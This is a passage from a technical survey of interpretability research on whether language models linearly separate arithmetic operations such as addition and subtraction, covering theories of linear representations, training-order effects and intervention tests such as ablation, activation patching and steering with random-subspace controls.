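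Wen and colleagues conclude that the model computes in a space that isn't yet aligned with its vocabulary. The gap between the probe and logit lens results may partly reflect the methods. A probe learns its own scale and offsets for each layer, while the logit lens uses those of the final layer. The gap would also be exaggerated if the lens had to pick the digit from the whole vocabulary, since the probe picks from only ten digits.

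Even so, the log-odds argument can't directly explain separation at layer 24, because it applies only to the final state. The study used only addition problems, with labels for digits, carries and column sums, so it doesn't show whether operations separate in the same way. The column sum (the total of the digits in one column, without the carry) became readable at the same layer as the correct digit. In this model, a probe would therefore have to identify the operation before layer 24 for us to rule out that it was reading the answer.

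### Where the next token names the operation

The log-odds argument does apply when the next token is the operation itself. After "Mia has 7 apples and eats 5. To find how many are left, we", the next word should be "subtract". If the model gives "subtract" a higher probability than "add" after every subtraction story, and a lower one after every addition story, a flat boundary separates the two kinds of story at that position. The argument also applies when an equation follows a story, because the next token after "She now has 7" could be a plus or a minus sign, and only the story determines which.

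Worked solutions in the training text contain many such positions, so next-token prediction should favor separating operations there. Because the model has to infer the operation from the story, this separation is better evidence of a functional concept than reading a visible sign would be. Later tokens can use attention to retrieve the result, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they do, or that the operation is still linearly separable once it reaches the equals sign.

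Other pretraining objectives make models predict operations at different positions. BERT is trained by masked prediction, which means filling in blanks. In "7 [blank] 5 = 12" the missing token is a plus sign, so a model that fills such blanks correctly has to separate addition from subtraction there. A causal model sees only earlier text, so at the same position it has only the "7" as context. A translation objective also makes models predict operation words, since "seven plus five" and "seven minus five" need different translations. But the source sentence already contains "plus" or "minus", so the model can translate it without working out which operation a problem requires.

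In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) presents a theory of both causal and masked prediction that links the distance between two tokens' output vectors to the difference between the contexts in which the tokens occur. Wang measures this difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two tokens occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they never share a context. In bare equations, plus and minus signs follow much the same text, so the Hellinger distance between them is small under causal prediction. Under masked prediction, the context also includes the second operand and the answer, which nearly always rule out one of the signs, so the distance is close to 1. The theory therefore predicts that the output vectors for the two signs are further apart in a masked model than in a causal one.

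This prediction is loose because the theorem allows an error of √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If the minus sign makes up one token in a thousand and the prediction error is 0.01, the allowed error is about 3.2, although the distance can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only when the prediction error is well below the token's frequency. Wang also gives a guarantee for linear probes, which splits their excess error into a part due to having few labelled examples and a part due to the representation. The second part is small only if the evidence for each class is nearly linear in the hidden state, which is the point in dispute for operations.

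### Theories with hidden concepts

More ambitious theories assume that hidden concepts generate the text, and derive how a model that predicts it well must represent them.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models concepts as yes-or-no variables. In this model, a text fixes some of the variables and leaves others open, and the next token reveals them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" follows.

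Their first theorem assumes that a concept has the same odds after every text that leaves it open, as it does when the concepts are independent. Under this assumption, changing the concept shifts the output vector in the same direction whatever the other concepts are, at least within the part of the space that such texts use. The difference between "king" and "queen" is then parallel to that between "man" and "woman". By analogy, the difference between "add" and "subtract" would be parallel to that between "adding" and "subtracting". Operations are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly, because their odds depend on the topic. For instance, shopping bills mostly call for addition, while stories about eating apples call for subtraction.

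Their second theorem replaces this condition with an assumption about training. To predict well, a model has to make the log-odds of "king" over "queen" large after texts that imply a man and very negative after texts that imply a woman. With the hidden states fixed, this amounts to classifying two points, w₁ and w₀, with the difference v between two output vectors. The loss is

exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v)

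Making v longer keeps lowering this loss, so gradient descent never stops lengthening it. The direction of v converges to the one that separates the two points with the widest margin. These two points are the same for every pair of tokens that differs only in gender, so the differences within these pairs all end up pointing the same way.

This explanation of parallel output vectors covers only part of training. It keeps the hidden states fixed, simplifies the loss, and includes just two contexts, each of which fixes a single concept. Jiang and colleagues report that linear representations also emerged in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts. However, while operations can satisfy the theory's basic assumption before a word such as "subtract", they violate it at the equals sign, because an answer of 4 doesn't reveal whether the model added or subtracted.

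Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that the next token reveals every concept. Their concepts can have any number of values, so one concept could be the operation, with the values add, subtract and multiply. The concepts also have to include the operands, because in this model the text influences the next token only through the concepts. The main result is

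h ≈ A ℓ + b

where ℓ lists the logarithm of the probability of every combination of concept values, given the text. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. It follows that two texts differing in only one concept should be linearly separable, provided that each text makes its concepts almost certain. "7 + 5 =" and "7 − 5 =" meet that proviso easily.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The theorem uses a set of reference tokens whose output vectors differ enough to span the whole space (the diversity condition), and these tokens must all suggest nearly the same concepts. Answers to arithmetic problems don't, because 4 and 12 come from entirely different problems. The researchers calculate A from the differences in what the reference tokens suggest, so the more closely the tokens meet this requirement, the less the concepts contribute to h. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of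 equal answers, because under the diversity condition, identical predictions after "3 + 1 =" and "9 − 5 =" still force identical final states.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on real models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, using pairs of texts that differed in one of 27 binary concepts. For each concept, they calculated the difference between the paired texts' hidden states and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier's direction closely matched the difference for its own concept but not the differences for the other 26. This is weak support for the theory because the differences and the classifiers came from the same pairs. A classifier trained on very few points in thousands of dimensions tends to point from one class towards the other whatever the network has learned, and unrelated directions in such a space are nearly at right angles, so an untrained network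 might well pass the same test.

Researchers could use hidden operators to test the logarithm in the formula. Suppose each worked example favours addition over multiplication by 99 to 1. The log-odds are 4.6 after one example and 23 after five, so if the formula holds, the separation between the two operations should grow about fivefold. If a model instead followed the probabilities themselves, as the small transformers that Yan, Yang and Zhong studied did, the separation would hardly change, because the probability of addition rises only from 99% to almost 100%.

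### What equally good predictors must share

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) proved in *All or None* that if two models give the same next-token probabilities after every possible text, an invertible linear map connects the parts of their final hidden states that affect the predictions. A concept that is linearly separable within that part in one model is therefore linearly separable in the other too. The rest of the hidden state can differ arbitrarily, so a linear separation found there in one model need not exist in the other.

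They define linear probing by the model's own answer to a question. For a text s and an added question q, a probe with weights W and offsets b must satisfy

softmax(W h(s) + b) = the model's probabilities for each reply after s followed by q

for every possible s. The hidden state before the question must therefore already contain the reply in linear form. If this holds in one of two equivalent models, it holds in both, provided that it depends only on the parts of the hidden states that affect predictions.

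Let s be "3 + 1 =" or "9 − 5 =", and let the question be "Is this addition or subtraction?" A competent model gives different replies because it can use attention to retrieve the sign. Under the diversity condition, however, a perfect predictor has identical final hidden states at the two equals signs, so no probe can reproduce both replies from those states, and the predictor lacks the property there. Without that condition, the final state could encode the operation in a part that doesn't affect the next token, so one perfect predictor might separate the operations while another doesn't.

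Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that real models may lack the capacity to match the true distribution of text, and so may not match each other. The theorem also doesn't cover middle layers, so two models could make identical predictions and still have completely different hidden states in the layers where a probe for operations is most useful.

### A hidden variable that helps later predictions

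The problem of equal answers concerns one calculation at a time. When several calculations in a row use the same hidden operation, identifying it helps a model predict later answers. After "7 # 5 = 12", a model that has inferred addition can predict the answer to "9 # 4 =". If three operations are equally likely and always give different answers, identifying the operation reduces the prediction loss on each later answer by log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This is a good reason to expect models to represent the operation, though not necessarily in a linearly separable form.

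*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hidden variable can become linearly separable in a very small network. Each training text had two subjects with an attribute each, such as two countries and a capital for each. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Recognizing whether the first attribute was correct helped predict the second. With many possible attributes, this reduces the loss on the second attribute by 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but by only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

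The network had one layer, whose attention averaged a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. Such averages can't separate correct pairs from incorrect ones. The vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so the two classes have the same midpoint, as in the XOR arrangement.

Normalization removes this obstacle. During training, the network learned to make the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute cancel, so correct pairs produced shorter vectors. Normalization then scaled all vectors to the same length, which magnified whatever remained in the shorter ones. One component of each vector marks the position in the text and equals 1 for every pair before normalization. If all the learned weights equal 1, the vector has a squared length of 2 for a correct pair and 3 for an incorrect one. Normalization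 changes the position component to 1/√2 (about 0.71) for correct pairs and 1/√3 (about 0.58) for incorrect ones, so a flat boundary between those values separates the two classes.

The researchers also trained small networks in which the embeddings and attention were free to change. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer network memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, but correct and incorrect pairs became linearly separable only after about 7,500. A probe could separate them only when applied after the normalization step. The separation never appeared when every training text was true. Deeper transformers trained on simple factual sentences also memorized the facts first and developed the separation later.

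The results for Pythia-6.9B are less clear. The researchers gave its checkpoints statements preceded by either true or false ones, and trained a probe to classify the preceding statements as true or false. They scored the probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 |
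| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 |

Separability and factual knowledge rose together instead of in two distinct phases. Separability started below chance, which suggests the measurements are noisy. The researchers suspect that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. They also found no evidence that normalization caused the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. So the small network shows one way the objective can make a hidden variable linearly separable, but the separation in large models seems to arise in another way.

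Some hidden operations may not need such a mechanism, because the stored operands and answers already separate addition from subtraction linearly. The pair "first minus second" and "second minus first" is more like the truth task, because it also forms an XOR arrangement.

### The order of training

Two networks with the same architecture, objective and final accuracy can still differ in whether they separate tasks linearly. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, showed this by changing only the order in which small transformers were trained on two tasks. Each prompt had four solved examples followed by a new string of five symbols. The answer was the string's first symbol in one task and its last in the other. As with "#", the prompt never named the task.

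The balanced curriculum drew half of its training prompts from each task throughout. The imbalanced one drew 90% from one task at first, and that share gradually fell to half. The researchers trained 100 networks on each curriculum and compared only those that reached at least 90% accuracy on new prompts for both tasks. In these networks, they also replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average to see which task depended on that block.

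| Curriculum | Networks that learned both tasks | "Copy first" without the second attention block | "Copy last" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 100 of 100 | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 22 of 100 | 51.9% | 42.9% |

A linear probe at the end of the prompt identified the task well only in the later layers of networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum. In those networks, the average hidden states for the two tasks were nearly orthogonal, while in the others they were very similar. The networks trained on the balanced curriculum could do both tasks, so they must have distinguished them somehow.

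In another experiment, the researchers took a prompt with examples of one task and restored parts of the network's activity from a prompt for the other. In the balanced networks, it was enough to restore the inputs from which the second attention block computes its keys. Keys determine which earlier tokens attention reads, so these networks probably marked the symbol to copy at its own position and needed no task label at the end of the prompt. In a language model, the arithmetic operation could similarly influence what attention retrieves without forming separate regions at the equals sign.

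It is unclear which curriculum pretraining resembles more. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the mix of operations should stay fairly constant within a stage, but midtraining adds a lot of mathematics. The study also used only two-layer networks trained on two tasks. Its results are therefore more useful as evidence that linear separation is optional than for predicting when large models will show it.

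### The amount of relevant text

A model can also answer correctly before it has learned the operation the question requires. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France occurs more often in the training text, so a model that chooses the more familiar name instead of comparing the areas will get this question wrong.

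One study trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with different amounts of synthetic comparisons. At each checkpoint, a logistic regression predicted the model's choices from three features: how often each name had occurred so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. Removing each feature in turn showed how much worse the regression became without it.

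The models first chose the more frequent name, a tendency that peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000. When synthetic comparisons made up none of the data, or 0.01% (about 110,000 tokens), the models ended up choosing by position and never learned to compare. With 0.1%, they went through a phase of choosing by position and began to compare at about step 2,500. With 1%, they skipped that phase and began to compare within the first 1,000 steps. When all names were about equally common, the early preference for frequent names was much weaker and the models began to compare sooner.

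The synthetic sentences had exactly the same wording as the test questions, so these amounts don't apply directly to ordinary text. But the phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which were trained without synthetic comparisons, although a phase was missing for some tasks and model sizes.

Countries with a larger area tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62), so a model that chooses the more familiar name is often right. Similarly, an early checkpoint might answer some additions correctly because it has seen those sums many times, without separating addition from subtraction, and this could mislead a study of operations. Chan and colleagues analysed the models' answers but did not probe their hidden states, so their study can't show when a separation appears. Researchers could use the same design to find out, by training small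 models on texts that differ only in how much arithmetic they contain, or in how common each operation is, and running the same probe on every checkpoint.

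## Testing whether the model uses the separation

A base model could separate the operations without using that separation to answer. The logic problems described earlier suggested such a gap, because probes could still read results after the capacity for them had collapsed. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a clearer case in Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to name the capital of a given city's country without being told the country. At the last token, probes identified the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, yet replacing the whole hidden state there with one from another prompt had no effect on the answer. At an earlier token, replacing only the part that encodes the country changed the answer in 79 percentage points more cases than replacing a random part. So a model can use information at one token but not at another. Probes can't detect this difference,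 so a researcher has to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes.

### Three ways to change the hidden state

The average hidden states of the three operations are three points, so they lie in a plane, and two perpendicular directions describe all the differences between them. Let P be the matrix whose columns are unit vectors in these directions. For any vector x, PPᵀx is then the part of x that lies along these directions.

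| Intervention | New hidden state |
|---|---|
| Deleting the directions (ablation) | h − PPᵀ(h − h̄) |
| Swapping in another problem's state (patching) | h + PPᵀ(h̃ − h) |
| Adding the difference of class means (steering) | h + α(μ₋ − μ₊) |

Here h̄ is the average over all problems, and h̃ is the state from the donor problem, which supplies the replacement. The averages for addition and subtraction are μ₊ and μ₋, and α sets the strength. A full swap replaces all of h with h̃.

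Deletion moves every problem to the same point in the plane. If the model relied on these directions, deleting them should remove information about the operation but leave the numbers intact. Answering "7 + 5 =" with 2 or 35, the results of subtraction and multiplication, would fit this, and so would applying one operation to every problem. An answer of 13 would suggest that the deletion had damaged the numbers instead.

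If the donor for a swap is "7 − 5 =" and its state already contains the answer, the model may write 2 simply because the swap copied that answer. A donor with different numbers, such as "9 − 4 =", avoids this problem because its answer is 5.

| Answer to "7 + 5 =" after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 12 | The swap had no effect |
| 2 | The operation moved, and the model applied it to 7 and 5 |
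| 5 | The donor's answer moved, or its numbers along with its operation |
| Anything else | The swap damaged the calculation |

With "9 × 4 =" as the donor, the answer that supports use is 35, and 36 would point to a transferred answer.

Steering has a similar weakness. If the second operand averages 5, sums are on average 10 larger than differences with the same operands, so the difference of class means may include a shift of −10 in the size of the answer. For "7 + 5 =", subtracting and shifting by −10 both give 2. For "20 + 3 =", subtracting gives 17 and shifting gives 13. A researcher should steer many problems with the same vector and check that each answer equals the first operand minus the second.

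### A different answer and the right different answer

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contains the published test most like the running example. The researchers ran a model on "Please calculate 78 + 62 =" but replaced the output of one attention block at the last token with its output for "78 − 62 =". At layer 14, this reduced the probability of the correct sum, 140, by more than 30%, so the block evidently brings in something the addition needs. Evidence of subtraction would also require the probability of 16 to rise, because a damaged calculation would lower the probability of 140 too.

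*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied a strict version of this standard to carries. Probes could read the carries in multi-digit additions from post-trained versions of Olmo-3-7B, but none of the changes to the hidden states that Dalton tested controlled them. Each change was meant to make the model continue as if the carry into one column were different, on problems where this should alter only one digit of the answer. One method, which learned which part of the hidden state to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs after supervised tuning and in 12.5% after all of post-training. Directly replacing the states of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced it.

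The test should score the whole answer, not only its first token. In a comparison task, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that swapping a full hidden state mostly produced a number with the predicted first digit but the wrong value. Reporting the probabilities of 12, 2, 5 and 35 alongside the written answer also helps, because a swap can shift the probabilities without changing the answer. In one model in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, a swap reduced the correct sign's lead, but the lead was so large that the model still wrote that sign.

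The steering strength needed to change an answer can also help show whether the model uses a direction. Wen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B along a direction for carries. Two correct answers, on problems far from the point where the carry changes, switched digits only at a strength of about 0.5. Two wrong answers, on problems close to that point, changed to the correct digit at 0.1 and 0.3. We would expect this pattern if the model used the direction, but it comes from four selected examples.

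The choice of layer also affects what a swap can show. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues exchanged individual dimensions between the vectors of two operators at layer 0. An edit that early is much like changing the signs in the prompt, so a changed answer would show only that the answer depends on the signs. At a late layer, the hidden state may already contain the answer. Even at a single middle layer, a failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the separation, because attention in later layers can retrieve information from the plus sign again and restore the addition. Repeating the swap at several consecutive layers makes this less likely.

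### Random subspaces and random directions

A large enough change to a hidden state can spoil an answer, so researchers usually compare a deletion or partial swap with the same intervention on a random subspace of the same dimension. If deleting two random directions lowers accuracy as much as deleting the two that separate the operations, the drop is no evidence that the model relies on those two in particular.

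However, a swap along random directions moves the hidden state much less than a swap along the same number of directions that the researcher chose to separate the states. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions capture on average 2/4,096 of the squared difference between two hidden states, so swapping along them moves the state only about 2% of the distance to the donor. The chosen directions could therefore have a larger effect simply because swapping along them moves the state further.

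Researchers also need to test random directions at equal strength. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which concerns the language a model writes in, scaled random vectors to exactly the length of the real steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the real axis, so adding it hardly moves the model's state along that axis. The same kind of control showed that the steering result of Sahoo and colleagues was weak, because several random directions did at least as well as the real one.

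Random directions are still a weak control, because few of them resemble anything the network normally produces. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared function vectors, which earlier sections treated as causal evidence, with other structured directions of the same length. A Llama model responded selectively to the direction for the task, but a Qwen model also responded to several of the others. For arithmetic, a fair control would be the direction from digits to number words, or from small operands to large ones. If either of these also changed the model's answer from 12 to 2, the effect would not be specific to the direction from addition to subtraction.

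Shih and colleagues also compared the length of each steering vector with the size of the natural change in the model's state when correct examples replace shuffled ones in the prompt. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Transplanting the correct prompt's last-token states through all remaining layers had a larger effect, of which the vectors produced 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Steering at the natural length did almost nothing, as did transplanting the state at a single layer.

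The tasks were changing verbs to the past tense and translating into Spanish, and the researchers had chosen settings where steering worked well. The failure at natural length means that a very large push can produce the right answer without recreating the state the model normally uses. It doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the natural state, because later layers could still use the shuffled examples. A study of operations should report whether α = 1, the natural distance between the class means, is enough to produce the right answer.

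### How a successful swap can mislead

Even a swap that beats every random control may act through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. An arithmetic version needs three coordinates:

- u is 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction, but no later layer reads it.
- w is 0 for every problem, although later layers would respond if it changed.
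- r is 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction, and the model uses it.

Suppose later layers add when 2w + r is positive and subtract when it is negative. An addition has the state (u, w, r) = (1, 0, 1), and a subtraction has (−1, 0, −1). A researcher replaces only the addition's component along the direction halfway between u and w with the subtraction's. The subtraction state minus the addition state is (−2, 0, −2), and its component along that direction is (−1, −1, 0), so the addition state becomes (0, −1, 1). Then 2w + r = −1, and the model subtracts. The swap changes the operation without changing r, the only coordinate that the model normally uses to choose it.

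Swapping u and w completely gives (−1, 0, 1), and the model adds as before, even though the smaller swap changes the answer. This mismatch is a useful warning sign. A more direct check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, here u, and swap along what remains. Since w is 0 in both problems, this swap changes nothing, so the apparent success isn't reproduced.

This also happens in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading direction in one feed-forward block reduced a model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the block's entire output scored −8% on the same scale. But a direction that passed the researchers' checks also had a larger effect than the corresponding full swap, so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is misleading. Some researchers also argue that such effects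 aren't always illusions and can be meaningful.

A swap can also transfer information other than what it is meant to test. Merin swapped the directions for an intermediate result in two-step arithmetic problems, which changed the final answer in 28 to 35% of pairs. After Merin removed the directions for a digit copied from the question, the swap changed the answer in only 1 to 3% of pairs, so almost all of the effect had come from the copied digit. In the running example, directions that seem to encode the operation could also encode the donor's operands or answer, so a researcher should remove the directions for the operands and answer from P before swapping.

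Shih and colleagues give a good example of an internal edit that a model uses in its later steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state of a small system after each of a series of moves. Then they flipped one hidden bit of the current state inside the network, leaving the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% when they edited random subspaces of equal size. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer. The arithmetic equivalent is an edit that makes the model subtract instead of add, so that it answers 2 for 7 + 5, 5 for 9 + 4 and 17 for 20 + 3.

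### Four verdicts on arithmetic in base models

Kumar and colleagues ran the most systematic interventions on base models. They gave GPT-J, Llama and Pythia two-digit additions and multiplications, each after the instruction "Output ONLY a number." They defined 108 concepts, 51 for addition and 57 for multiplication, such as an operand, a carry, a digit of the answer or whether the first operand is even. They analyzed each concept at five layers of each model, for a total of 1,620 combinations. They repeated the analysis with two kinds of preprocessing and pooled the results for the later tests.

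| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Averages for the concept's values differ more than with shuffled values | 89% of 1,620 |
| Shape | A named shape fits better than a smooth curve | A ribbon or torus in all 338 clear cases |
| Ownership | The shape's advantage grows when related concepts are removed | 19% of 1,330 owned, 81% inherited |
| Causal use | Deleting the shape's directions changes the answer's score more than deleting random ones | About 42% of 1,330 |

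A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles. To test ownership, the researchers calculated g, the log evidence for the best shape minus that for a smooth cubic curve. They then deleted the directions of the related concepts from the hidden states and calculated the difference again, as g⊥. The verdict depends on

Δ = g − g⊥

and the shape counts as owned only if Δ is below zero, meaning that it stands out more after the deletion.

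The sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J is one of the 46 cases that passed all four tests. Removing the directions for the separate digits raised the evidence gap from 29,580 to 55,758, so the two digits alone don't explain the ribbon's shape. Deleting all the probe's directions for this sum cut accuracy by 56.6 points, and deleting only those that the ribbon occupied cut it by 35.5, so the model depends on these directions when it adds.

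Across all 1,330 cases, deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average. Deleting only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% of the probe's causal effect. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J. The shape had at most five dimensions, compared with a median of nine for the probe. Most of the largest effects occurred at the middle layers, and deletion had little effect at layer 4.

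The threshold for causal use was fairly low. The correct answer's score had to change by at least 0.5 more than it did on average with five random subspaces. A difference of 0.5 shifts the answer's odds against a token with an unchanged score by a factor of about 1.6, which is far from changing the model's answer from 12 to 2. The random subspaces had the same number of dimensions as the real ones, but the researchers note that they hold much less of the variance in the hidden states. The researchers also say they can't rule out a dormant pathway like the one described above.

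None of these results concerns the choice between operations, because each case contained only additions or only multiplications. Kumar and colleagues also read and changed the hidden state only at the final equals sign, so the results can't show whether a model uses a concept at an earlier token. They kept only problems that the model answered correctly, which excluded 23% of Pythia's additions. If the model gets some problems wrong because it picks the wrong operation, this selection removes them.

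The ownership rule is also biased towards "inherited" when a concept is a sum or other function of related concepts. In multiplication, the last digit of the answer is 1 when the product of the operands' last digits is 1, 21 or 81. The average hidden state for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted mean of the averages for those three products. The same holds for every other final digit, so deleting the directions for the products should also delete the directions for the final digit. As this predicts, all 30 verdicts for the final digit in multiplication were "inherited". They would have been the same even if the model computed the digit in a separate step. The rule also counts a concept as inherited if its representation is the sum of the representations of related concepts, or if the deletion changes nothing. If a related concept is missing from the list, that can cause the opposite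 error.

Extending the method to operations would raise the same difficulty. With operands up to 99, every answer above 198 comes from a multiplication, because no sum is larger. The directions a researcher finds for answer size would then include part of any separate marker for multiplication, and removing them would make the operation look inherited from answer size. Using problems with matched answers across operations would reduce this risk.

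### Many narrow rules

A model might also separate the operations and depend on that separation without having any single representation of "add" or "subtract". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) explains arithmetic as the combined effect of many neurons that each apply a narrow rule. A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward network. When active, it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, which can raise the scores of particular answers.

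"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" studied Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all without further tuning on arithmetic, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama-3 8B responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when an operand was even, when the answer had a certain remainder, or when the two operands were equal. Each neuron that responds to "226 − 68 =" gives the correct answer, 158, only a small advantage, but these advantages add up.

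About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic at the last token. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one kind of rule, counting a match when the problems that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule predicted. They acknowledge that people chose the kinds of rule, so a different list might describe the neurons differently.

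Experiments that disable neurons support this account. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. For a given problem, disabling neurons whose rules applied to it lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't. In Pythia, disabling 25 such applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint from step 23,000 to the end of pretraining at step 143,000. The rules therefore seem to come from pretraining and to matter from early on.

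It is less clear how much the rules differ between operations. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, and that the neurons common to two operators make up on average 54% of the two sets combined. For two sets of 3,200 neurons, that means about 2,240 in common, or 70% of each set. The 45% therefore seems to describe the combined set, and most of an operator's important neurons also matter for any one other operator. This overlap makes sense for a rule such as "the first operand is even", which doesn't depend on the operator. The operators also share their most important layers in GPT-J, where Stolfo and colleagues found that the feed-forward effect peaks at layers 19 and 20 for all four.

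Even a modest number of operation-specific rules could produce separable regions. Suppose 50 neurons respond only to additions and 50 only to subtractions, and each responds to a tenth of its operation's problems. An addition then activates about five addition neurons and no subtraction neurons. A probe that subtracts the number of active subtraction neurons from the number of active addition neurons gets about 5 for additions and −5 for subtractions, so a flat boundary separates the two. But no single neuron represents addition in general, and later layers don't have to use the total that the probe computes.

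Steering should reveal this, because the difference of class means lowers every addition neuron's contribution by a tenth of its active value and raises every subtraction neuron's by the same amount, whether or not the neuron's rule fits 7 and 5. At ten times this strength, all 50 subtraction neurons contribute fully. They raise the scores of answers to all kinds of subtraction, with no particular advantage for 2, so the model may stop answering 12 without switching to 2. A partial swap with "9 − 4 =" would activate the rules for 9 and 4, so the model would tend to answer 5.

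The rules still depend on information about which operation to perform. In Llama-3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that copies information from the operator token to the last token for all four operations. When they stopped earlier tokens from influencing what the head copied, the model's arithmetic didn't get worse, so the head seems to copy only the sign. This means there is a common signal before the rules apply, and it could make the operations separable well before layer 16, where the answer becomes readable. But because the signal comes from the operator token, this head can't supply it in a story about eating apples, which has no such token.

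So the interventions have to come before the rules act. If steering "7 + 5 =" towards subtraction before layer 16 makes the model answer 2, while the same kind of edit in later layers only stops it from answering 12, the model uses a common signal early on and many separate rules later. To test whether that signal stands for more than the minus sign, a researcher can use a story as the donor prompt, such as "Mia has 9 apples and eats 4. She now has". If swapping only the operation directions from that story into "7 + 5 =" still makes the model answer 2, the story and the minus sign share a subtraction signal that the model can apply to new numbers.
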